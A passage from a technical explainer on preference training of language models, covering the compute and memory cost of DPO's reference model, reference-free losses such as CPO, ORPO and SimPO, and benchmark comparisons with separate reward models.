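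Drawing the training pairs from the reference policy, as in the standard DPO recipe, can also help. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 developers found that at least some of the responses should come from the model being trained. But the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Drawing the pairs from the model itself isn't always enough. In the refusal experiment, Gemma and Llama generated their own training responses and still ended up refusing less.

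A developer can check for drift without any new labels. Displacement shows up as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses, which the software already computes for the loss. To estimate the KL divergence, the developer samples a batch of responses from the current policy and computes their log-probabilities under both the policy and the reference.

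## What the reference forward pass costs

DPO runs every training response through two models, the policy and the reference. The reference needs much less compute and memory than the policy, because only the policy needs a backward pass, gradients and an optimizer.

### Operations per pair

For each token, a forward pass uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2NT$ operations to process $T$ tokens. A backward pass takes about $4NT$ because it computes the gradients of the loss with respect to both the inputs and the weights of each layer, and each set of gradients takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. These estimates leave out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which also take roughly twice as many operations in the backward pass as in the forward pass.

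Here $T$ covers both responses in a preference pair, each with its own copy of the prompt. DPO then costs

$$\underbrace{2NT + 4NT}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{2NT}_{\text{reference}} = 8NT$$

The reference forward pass accounts for a quarter of the total computation, adding a third to the $6NT$ operations the same loss would need without it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a prompt of 100 tokens and two responses of 400 tokens each, $T$ is 1,000 and each pair takes $5.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations. On a GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, one pass through 60,000 such pairs takes 2 hours and 20 minutes, including 35 minutes for the reference.

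Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, measure the saving in forward passes. They point out that their loss, also called ORPO, halves the number of passes from four to two because it uses no reference model. DPO needs four because it runs each of the two responses through both the policy and the reference. Each pass covers about half of the pair's tokens and takes about $NT$ of compute, so dropping two saves $2NT$. The backward pass still requires $4NT$, so total compute falls by a quarter, not by half.

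ORPO can also save a training stage, because it includes a supervised loss on the chosen responses. Hong and colleagues first trained their DPO models with one pass of supervised fine-tuning on those responses, which takes about $3NT$ of compute per pair. One pass each of fine-tuning and DPO takes $11NT$, compared with $6NT$ for ORPO alone. But Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, got better results from ORPO when they started it from a fine-tuned model, which adds the $3NT$ for fine-tuning.

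Many developers also save memory by doing extra computation. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, which take up a lot of memory. With activation recomputation, or gradient checkpointing, the software stores only some of them and recalculates the rest during the backward pass. This adds up to one more forward pass for the policy, raising its total to about $8NT$. The reference has no backward pass, so it stays at $2NT$. That is a fifth of the combined total, and a quarter more computation than the loss would need without a reference. Recomputation is on by default in TRL, an open-source training library, according to Hugging Face's documentation page *DPO Trainer*.

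The proportions change if the reference is a different size from the policy. The largest reference that Wu and Echarghaoui used had 28 times as many parameters as their policy, so it would account for about 90 per cent of the arithmetic.

### Memory for the weights

Training a parameter takes eight times as much memory as storing it. This is the usual count for the Adam optimizer in mixed precision, where the software does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates don't vanish in rounding:

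| Contents | Bytes per parameter | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's running average of the gradients | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradients | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

The policy needs the memory in all five rows, while the frozen reference needs only the first. Together they take 126 GB, so dropping the reference saves 11 per cent of this memory.

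The saving depends on the reference's precision. TRL loads a policy in 32-bit precision if the developer gives the model's name without specifying a precision, and a reference at that precision would take 28 GB. Hugging Face's *Training customization* shows how to load the reference with 8-bit weights, which would take 7 GB. But rounding the weights changes the reference's log-probabilities slightly, so it is no longer an exact copy of the starting policy, and the loss on a pair no longer starts at exactly 0.693.

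### Memory for the vocabulary

At every token, DPO uses only the log-probability of the token that actually comes next, but calculating it takes the model's outputs for the whole vocabulary. If $z_v$ is the model's output for entry $v$, the log-probability of token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = z_{y_t} - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. By default, TRL puts eight pairs in a batch on each GPU and cuts sequences off at 1,024 tokens. A full batch is therefore 16 sequences, or 16,384 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, that makes 2.1 billion numbers, which take 4.2 GB at 16 bits each. The policy also needs a gradient for each of them, which can take as much space again. A reward model needs 16 scores for the same batch.

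The reference model needs no gradients, and the software can discard its outputs after computing the log-probabilities. But Hugging Face's sample code for a custom loss runs the policy first and holds both models' outputs in memory at once. Running the reference first would avoid this, as would processing the tokens in small chunks and keeping only the results.

### Measured savings

Meng and colleagues measured the difference when they introduced SimPO, which also uses no reference policy. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20 per cent less time than an ordinary implementation of DPO and used about 10 per cent less peak memory per GPU.

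Both figures are close to the counts above. Removing the reference model should reduce the arithmetic by 25 per cent without activation recomputation and by 20 per cent with it, although run time also depends on how fast the GPUs can move data. The 10 per cent figure is close to the 11 per cent for weights and optimizer state, but this may be partly coincidence, since peak memory also includes activations and vocabulary outputs.

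Meng and colleagues concede in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if the software ran the reference model separately from preference training, but they say this isn't standard practice.

Lambert gives a much larger figure, writing that simple implementations of DPO double the memory used and that computing the reference's log-probabilities in advance halves the peak. This can't be right for ordinary training of all the weights, where the policy takes 112 GB and the reference 14 GB. It could be right for each GPU if the software splits the policy's 112 GB across eight GPUs but puts a complete reference on each, because every GPU then holds 14 GB for each model. It is also about right when the policy's weights are frozen and training adjusts only a small add-on.

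Other papers say the reference model adds overhead but don't measure it. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) write in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* that DPO's second model "significantly increases GPU usage", but their main comparisons cover only answer quality and length.

### Computing the reference's log-probabilities once

A frozen reference gives a response the same log-probability every time. The software can therefore run the reference over the whole dataset before training, store the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses for each pair, and remove the reference from memory. For 60,000 pairs, these take about half a megabyte. The loss depends only on their difference, the reference gap, but keeping both lets the developer track the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses separately.

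Over $E$ passes through the data, ordinary DPO takes $8ENT$ operations, while DPO with stored reference values takes $(6E + 2)NT$. For three passes, TRL's default, that is $20NT$ instead of $24NT$, a saving of a sixth. With a single pass, storing the values saves no arithmetic, since the reference still has to process every pair once. It still saves memory, because the reference is no longer loaded when training allocates memory for the policy's gradients and optimizer. The reference can also process larger batches than the policy, because it doesn't have to keep activations for a backward pass.

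Storing the reference log-probabilities saves more compute if a developer reuses them across training runs. They don't depend on $\beta$ or the learning rate, so one run of the reference model is enough for a whole search over these settings. Trying five values of $\beta$, with one pass through the data for each, takes $32NT$ FLOPs with stored values and $40NT$ without.

In TRL this option is called `precompute_ref_log_probs`, and it is off by default. EasyDeL, another training library, has an option of the same name, according to EasyDeL's documentation. Hugging Face lists three features that don't work with it in TRL:

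- updating the reference during training, which would make the stored values out of date;
- streaming datasets, which the software reads as it trains;
- the Liger Kernel, a set of GPU routines that Hugging Face says cut memory use in language-model training by 60 per cent.

Because of the last restriction, a developer who needs to save memory has to choose between two ways to do it, and using the stored values may not be the better one.

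Storing the reference log-probabilities also fails when the responses don't exist before training starts. Online DPO and the hybrid method from the previous section therefore need the reference model available throughout training.

Saved reference log-probabilities may no longer match the policy's if the text changes after they are computed. For example, if the developer raises the cut-off from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens but keeps the old values, the policy's log-probabilities for long responses will include tokens that the reference's leave out. A first loss far from 0.693 can reveal the mismatch.

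### Using one set of weights for both models

Developers with little memory often train a low-rank adapter instead of the whole model, a method called LoRA. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, so that the layer uses

$$W + s\,BA$$

with a fixed scale $s$. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, and together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8 per cent as many. LoRA usually trains between 0.1 and 1 per cent as many parameters as full training, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*.

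The frozen weights are still those of the starting model, so the software can run the reference model by leaving out $BA$. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* describes a torchtune function that does this. It switches off every adapter in the model and switches them back on after the reference pass.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights take 14 GB, and an adapter with 1 per cent as many parameters takes about 1.1 GB, including its gradients and optimizer state. A separate reference model would add another 14 GB, so running the reference pass on the same weights with the adapter switched off saves nearly half the memory, close to Lambert's figure.

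Using the model without its adapter as the reference doesn't save any arithmetic, because the model still has to process each response twice, once with the adapter and once without. Since the frozen weights need no gradients, the policy's backward pass falls from about $4NT$ operations to $2NT$, which brings the policy's total to $4NT$. The reference pass still takes $2NT$, so its share of the compute rises to a third. A developer can reduce this by running the model without its adapter once, before training, and storing the results. Three passes through the data then take $14NT$ instead of $18NT$.

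Adapter switching isn't possible when training changes all the weights, because it overwrites the original ones. Switching can also produce the wrong reference. If a developer does supervised fine-tuning with an adapter and then trains the same adapter with DPO, switching it off gives the model from before fine-tuning, but the reference should be the fine-tuned model. To avoid this, the developer can merge the first adapter into the weights and add a new one for DPO. They can also keep a frozen copy of the first adapter and switch between the two, which takes far less memory than a second model.

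The method doesn't help if the developer wants an unrelated model as the reference, such as a stronger one. TRL also doesn't support updating the reference when a policy trained with an adapter has no separate reference model.

### The cost of the whole pipeline

Training a reward model with $N$ parameters takes about $6NT$ floating-point operations per pair and needs no reference model. The actual count is slightly lower because a scalar output layer replaces the one that covers the whole vocabulary. With internal states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000, the replaced layer has about 0.5 billion weights.

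If the developer only wants to rank responses, the work ends there. Training a chatbot on the scores takes a further stage of reinforcement learning, which needs a reference for its KL penalty. PPO usually also trains a value network, which predicts the reward that a partly written response will earn. If all four networks have $N$ parameters, the approximate costs for each token of a response are:

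| Step | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Policy writes the response | $2N$ |
| Reward model scores it | $2N$ |
| Reference computes log-probabilities | $2N$ |
| Value network predicts the reward | $2N$ |
| Training the policy | $6N$ |
| Training the value network | $6N$ |
| Total | $20N$ |

The reference forward pass is only a tenth of this total. DPO takes $8N$ per token in total and doesn't generate responses. Generation takes $2N$ per token, but it is slower than the other networks' forward passes because the policy has to produce tokens one at a time, while those networks can process a finished response all at once. PPO often trains on each batch of responses several times, and each extra round adds $12N$ per token.

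The four networks also need twice as much memory as DPO. With 7 billion parameters each, the two in training take 224 GB and the two frozen ones take 28 GB, for a total of 252 GB, compared with 126 GB for DPO.

Reinforcement learning can't use reference values stored before training, because the policy generates its responses during training. Adapters still help, and in PPO they can also remove the need for a separate reward model. TRL lets a developer supply the policy, the reference and the reward model from one base model with several adapters. Hugging Face describes this as experimental and says nobody has extensively tested whether the training converges.

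### Scoring responses after training

A reward model scores a response with one forward pass. DPO's implicit reward takes two, because it compares the log-probabilities of the policy and the reference. Scoring 16 candidate responses of 500 tokens each, including the prompt, takes $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and $2.2 \times 10^{14}$ with an implicit reward from two models of that size. The weights take 14 GB for the reward model and 28 GB for the pair, unless the pair shares a base model through an adapter.

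Responses from elsewhere, such as a dataset or another chatbot, require a forward pass through both the policy and the reference. If the policy generated the responses and the software recorded their log-probabilities at the time, only the reference has to run. Values stored during training can't be reused for new responses.

A separate reward model can also be much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. At those sizes, computing an implicit reward would take about 58 times as much arithmetic per response as running the reward model, or about 29 times if the policy's log-probabilities were already available.

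## Pairwise policy losses without a reference

The simplest way to avoid running a reference policy is to leave it out of the loss. A response's score is then just $\beta$ times its log-probability under the policy, and the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta)$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy gap. This is the DPO loss with a reference gap of zero. The best-known reference-free methods, CPO, ORPO and SimPO, all modify this loss, and each adds something to make up for the missing reference.

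### A uniform reference

The reference gap is zero on every pair if the reference policy gives all responses the same probability. Suppose responses have a maximum length, so that there are a finite number $M$ of them, and let $U$ be the distribution that gives each a probability of $1/M$. The policy's KL divergence from $U$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, U) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \big( M \, \pi(y \mid x) \big) = \log M - H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

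$H$ is the policy's entropy. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and highest for one that gives every response equally often. Since $\log M$ is a constant, the KL-penalised objective of RLHF becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] + \beta H(\pi)$$

Without a reference policy, the objective rewards variety in the policy's outputs instead of penalizing movement away from the reference. This is known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) proved that the reference-free loss corresponds to this objective. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the loss from it using the same steps that derive DPO from the KL-penalized objective.

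The optimal policy is now proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, without the reference probability as a factor. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta = 1$, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With the original reference, which favoured A, the probabilities were 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

The change is far more drastic with real text, because nearly all of the $10^{1000}$ possible responses in the earlier 200-token example are nonsense. Suppose every sensible response has a reward 10 points higher than every nonsensical one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes each sensible response $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely as each nonsensical one. But nonsensical responses outnumber sensible ones by far more than that, so the policy would almost always write nonsense. An ordinary reference policy prevents this by giving nonsense a tiny probability.

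In practice, training never gets near this optimum. The policy usually starts as a fine-tuned model that rarely writes nonsense, and the loss is computed only on the recorded pairs. The results of a reference-free method therefore depend heavily on the initial model and on when training stops.

### Why summed log-probabilities favour short responses

Every token adds a negative number to a response's log-probability, so longer responses tend to have lower ones. For example, a 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a total of −100, while a 200-token response with an average of −0.8 has a total of −160. The longer response is more predictable per token, but at $\beta = 0.1$ its score in the reference-free loss is 6 lower.

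The pair has a weight of only 0.002 if the labeler chose the shorter response, because that response already scores much higher, and 0.998 if the labeler chose the longer one. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in which the longer response won, and raises the probabilities of long responses to make up for their lower scores. As a result, the model can learn to write long responses even though the score favours short ones.

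DPO largely avoids this because the reference's log-probability also falls with length. When training starts, the policy and the reference both assign the two responses log-probabilities of −160 and −100, so the log-ratios are zero and the weight is 0.5 whichever response was preferred.

Meng and colleagues measured the effect on held-out responses, using the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token. The correlation was 0.82 for a model trained on summed log-probabilities without a reference, 0.59 for one trained with DPO, and 0.34 for one trained with SimPO, which divides the sum by length.

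### CPO

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) keeps the summed log-probability as its score and adds a supervised loss on the chosen response:

$$-\log \sigma\big( \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed contrastive preference optimization (CPO) for machine translation. They justify using a uniform reference by proving a bound. If DPO's reference policy exactly matched the distribution of the preferred responses, the DPO loss would be at most the uniform-reference loss plus a constant. Lowering the uniform-reference loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss with that ideal reference.

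The shape of the pairwise loss explains why such a bound exists. If the ideal policy never finds the rejected response likelier than the chosen one, its gap $\Delta_w$ is zero or positive. The slope of the loss never exceeds 1, so subtracting $\beta \Delta_w$ inside the sigmoid can raise the loss by at most that amount:

$$-\log \sigma\big( \beta (\Delta_\theta - \Delta_w) \big) \le -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta) + \beta \Delta_w$$

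The last term doesn't depend on the policy being trained, but it can be large, which makes the bound loose. In the theorem, the reference is the model that training is meant to produce, whereas in ordinary DPO it is the model that training starts from. The bound therefore doesn't show that CPO approximates ordinary DPO.

In CPO, the supervised term restrains the policy. In the worked pair, where the chosen response has a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −45, the pairwise term at $\beta = 0.1$ pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.062 each. With $\lambda = 1$, the supervised term pushes the chosen response up with an additional strength of 1, which works against likelihood displacement. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, describe such terms as a way to stop training from degenerating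 when the data cover few of the possible responses.

### ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) supplements supervised fine-tuning with a mild penalty on the rejected response. Hong and colleagues added the penalty after they trained OPT-350M, a small language model, only on the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data and found that the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose too. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the general style of the data, which the chosen and rejected responses share.

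ORPO first converts a response's average log-probability into a typical probability per token, $p$, and uses the log-odds of $p$ as the score:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\left( \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right), \qquad s_\theta(x, y) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\big( s_\theta(x, y_c) - s_\theta(x, y_r) \big)$$

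If the chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the rejected one −0.8, the values of $p$ are 0.61 and 0.45 and the scores are 0.43 and −0.20. The pairwise part of the loss is 0.42 before weighting. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. At 0.1, the pairwise part contributes 0.04 to the loss, compared with 0.5 from the supervised part. ORPO is therefore mostly supervised fine-tuning, and the supervised loss keeps the text sensible, as the reference does in DPO.

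Using log-odds instead of average log-probabilities multiplies each response's gradient by $1/(1-p)$. This factor is close to 1 for an unlikely response and reaches 10 when $p$ is 0.9. It therefore amplifies the gradient most when the likelihood is high, not when it is low, as Hong and colleagues write.

ORPO's results look strong, although the comparisons with DPO are weak. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, won 6.35 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after ORPO, against 0.78 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With Llama-2-7B, the researchers could not evaluate the output of either the supervised fine-tuned model or the DPO model built on it, so the problem began before DPO. The first Mistral-7B model trained with ORPO scored 11.33 per cent, just ahead of the 10.99 per cent of Zephyr-β, an open chatbot trained from the same base with DPO, but the standard errors are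 about one percentage point and the two models had different training data.

### SimPO

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) uses the average log-probability per token directly and requires the chosen response to lead by a target margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

Meng and colleagues wanted the score to match what guides the model when it generates text, which they describe as roughly the average log-probability. They found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit rewards ranked correctly, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability.

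SimPO's $\beta$ is on a different scale from DPO's because SimPO divides the summed log-probability by the response length. The best settings for SimPO were between 2.0 and 2.5, compared with 0.1 or 0.01 for DPO. For a 200-token response, a $\beta$ of 2 in SimPO multiplies the summed log-probability by 0.01, the same factor as in DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.01.

This table returns to the two responses of 100 and 200 tokens and shows the weight that each loss gives the pair, depending on which response the labeler chose:

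| Loss | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| DPO at the start of training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ORPO, pairwise part | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The margin raises both of SimPO's weights, because the loss stays high until the chosen response's average log-probability is well above the rejected one's. Çağatan and Akgün call it a fixed substitute for DPO's reference margin, which varies from pair to pair. In effect, every pair gets the same positive reference gap, so a pair's loss can't be low while the rejected response still has the higher average log-probability.

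Meng and colleagues tested both parts by removing them. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent:

| | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without dividing by length | 11.9 | 19.1 |

When SimPO did not divide a response's log-probability by its length, it performed well below DPO and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Raising the margin improved the answers up to a point. Raising it further made them worse, even though the scores ranked held-out pairs more accurately.

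Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that neither part follows from the maximum-entropy objective, and they treat both as practical fixes. In the derivation, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses have the same coefficient. If the coefficient were $\beta/|y|$, the term would cancel only for responses of equal length.

SimPO has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, not even a supervised loss. Meng and colleagues report that the policy's KL divergence from its starting point still stayed reasonably small, which they credit to a small learning rate, varied training data and language models' general resistance to forgetting. But they measured the divergence on held-out chosen responses, and a policy can also move towards responses that no dataset contains, as the section on drift explained. They concede that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the policy's output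 degenerates, though they saw no collapse with well-chosen settings.

### Benchmark results

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on four starting models, tuning each method separately. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent, were:

| Starting model | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 15.1 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
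| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, but CPO and ORPO did worse than DPO every time, so removing the reference is not an advantage in itself. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, SimPO's lead over DPO ranged from 1.2 to 7.5 points. CPO scored higher than SimPO there on the instruction-tuned Mistral model, with 22.6 per cent against 21.0. CPO's answers were on average 50 per cent longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length.

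A SimPO version of Google's Gemma-2-9B scored 72.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 51.1 for the original and well above GPT-4 Turbo's 55.0. On Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, it rose from 36th place to 25th. That was the best result for a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters as of September 2024, but much more modest than one would expect from its AlpacaEval score. A stronger reward model had also picked its training pairs.

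The advantage is confined to chat. Liu, Fang and colleagues followed the same training recipe but tested the models on six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning and knowledge. These are the averages:

| Starting model | Before preference training | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 25.4 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.6 | 26.4 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 34.9 | 34.2 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 33.7 |
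| Llama-3-8B, base | 31.9 | 33.9 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 38.6 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 37.3 | 37.8 |

DPO beat SimPO on three of the four models, by half a point or less. ORPO's lead on the Mistral base model comes mostly from one test of following precise instructions, on which it scored 28.4 and DPO scored 11.1. On the instruction-tuned models, none of these four methods improved on the starting point. Liu, Fang and colleagues write that ORPO had the highest average on both base models, but in their figures for Llama-3-8B it scored below SimPO and below SLiC-HF, which scored 35.1. SLiC-HF is an older reference-free method that also combines summed log-probabilities with a supervised term. It replaces the sigmoid loss with one that drops to zero once the policy gap reaches a set margin.

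### The controlled comparison

In their survey, Liu, Fang and colleagues also report that Liu, Liu and Cohan consider the reference crucial. Liu, Liu and Cohan compared DPO with two alternative scores, and neither outperformed DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$. The first score was the policy's own log-probability for the response. The second was the log-probability of the prompt given the response. By Bayes' rule,

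$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + \log p(x)$$

and $\log p(x)$ cancels because both responses have the same prompt. The second score therefore amounts to DPO with $p(y)$, the probability of the response without any prompt, as the reference. The survey describes both variants as reference-free, but only the first one is.

The result doesn't contradict SimPO's. For a controlled comparison, Liu, Liu and Cohan changed the score and left out the extra restraints that other reference-free methods rely on. Meng and colleagues also found that the loss on summed log-probabilities does worse than DPO, even with a margin. Both sets of results suggest that dropping the reference without replacing it is a bad idea, but they don't settle whether DPO's reference is better than dividing by length.

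### How much depends on tuning

Liu, Liu and Cohan also showed how sensitive DPO is to $\beta$. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| $\beta$ | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate output |

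The developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had both used $\beta = 0.1$. A comparison with DPO at that value would understate what DPO can do. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that choosing a better $\beta$ alone put DPO ahead of ORPO, reversing the published order. The best value also differs between models. At 0.01, Mistral had its best score, but Tulu scored lower than before training.

These runs are also relevant to SimPO's rationale. As $\beta$ fell from 0.1 to 0.005, the share of held-out pairs for which the Mistral policy assigned a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Yet its answers were worse at 0.005 than at any other value tested. Agreement between the policy's probabilities and the labels does not guarantee good text, whether it comes from a small $\beta$ or a reference-free score.

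Meng and colleagues did tune DPO, but teams get very different results from it. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, described earlier, DPO scored 22.6, 35.1, 24.3 and 40.9 per cent on the same four kinds of starting model. The first three scores are higher than those Meng and colleagues reported for SimPO. The two teams may have used different settings or data, so this doesn't prove that DPO is better. But on three of the four models, the lead over DPO that Meng and colleagues found for SimPO was smaller than the difference between the two teams' DPO scores. Çağatan and Akgün also had trouble reproducing DPO results on Anthropic's dialogue data. One implementation didn't beat the supervised model, and results varied widely from run to run.

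The reference term may also matter less when the starting model wrote both responses in a pair. Both are probably fairly typical of that model's output, so their average log-probabilities under it should be similar, leaving the reference little to correct once the loss divides by length. Responses from other models can differ much more, which would make the reference term more informative. Meng and colleagues' results offer little support for this idea. They generated new pairs with each instruction-tuned model but used UltraFeedback's existing responses for the base models. SimPO's lead over DPO was 5.3 and 4.4 points with the new pairs, and 6.4 and 3.8 points with the existing ones.

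### Whether the reference prevents collapse

Rafailov and colleagues included a method without a reference among their original baselines. They called it unlikelihood, and it maximises the log-probability of the chosen response while minimising that of the rejected one:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. On summarisation prompts, its output degenerated into repeated words. This may look like evidence that a policy needs a reference, but the method also lacks the sigmoid, whose weight shrinks as the gap widens. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the unweighted loss discussed earlier.

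This experiment could not have detected any benefit from a reference, because replacing each log-probability in the unlikelihood loss with a log-ratio would only add a constant to the loss, leaving the gradient unchanged.

A fair test keeps the sigmoid and changes only the reference, as Agarwal and colleagues did. They trained T5, a 770-million-parameter language model, to summarise Reddit posts using the logistic loss (the usual pairwise loss) and the squared loss of IPO, each with and without the reference. They used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge the summaries against those of the starting model.

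With the logistic loss, the versions with and without a reference improved at the same rate, peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. In direct comparisons of their summaries, the judge slightly preferred the version without a reference early on. After about 5,000 steps it strongly preferred the version with a reference, but by then both produced bad summaries. With the squared loss, neither version collapsed, and the one with a reference was consistently better. Agarwal and colleagues report a small but consistent loss of quality from dropping the reference, which fits the results for the squared loss but not the logistic loss.

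The policies' log-probabilities show why the loss function mattered more than the reference. By the end of training with the logistic loss, the average log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses was about 73 both with a reference (measured relative to it) and without one. With the squared loss, the gap stayed below 5 because that loss penalises gaps beyond its target. None of these runs divided log-probabilities by length or used a supervised term, and they cover one small model and one task. Even so, they show that a reference does not stop DPO from collapsing when training goes on too long.

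### Entropy in place of the KL penalty during reinforcement learning

Çağatan and Akgün asked whether the maximum-entropy objective also works in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses throughout training and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using either the usual KL penalty or an entropy bonus divided by response length. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

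At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all the models with the entropy bonus over-optimised, meaning their reward-model scores kept rising while their summaries got worse. Training with the KL penalty remained stable at this rate. Lowering the rate to $10^{-7}$ stabilised the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. But the 1-billion model did about as well with no entropy bonus, so the bonus can't have been what stabilised it. The 2.8-billion model failed to beat its starting point even at half that rate. Each configuration had a single run, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worst.

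Entropy tended to rise in the runs that over-optimised and fall in the stable ones. This is consistent with the calculation for the uniform reference, in which there are far more ways to add variety with nonsense than with sensible text. The KL penalty encourages the policy to stay with text that the reward model can score accurately, but an entropy bonus does not.

These failures don't carry over directly to SimPO, which trains on fixed pairs. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the limits of the dataset and the target margin partly substitute for the reference. SimPO also generates no responses during training and uses no separate reward model, so training can't steer the policy toward text that such a model overrates.

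## Measured differences between separate reward models and DPO

Researchers have compared separate reward models with DPO in two ways. Some treat the trained DPO policy as a scorer and count how often its implicit reward scores the better of two responses higher. Others compare the chatbot that DPO produces with one trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores. The first comparison is easier to make fair, because both scorers can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same pairwise loss.

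### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of scorer from three instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogue data or Chatbot Arena. The researchers then tested each scorer on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. These are the average accuracies over the nine combinations of model and training data:

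| Test pairs | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training dataset | 76.6% | 76.7% |
| From the five other datasets | 66.3% | 63.5% |

On familiar data, the separate reward model and DPO performed about equally, with the reward model ahead in 52 per cent of the experiments. On unfamiliar data, the reward model was ahead in more than 90 per cent of them.

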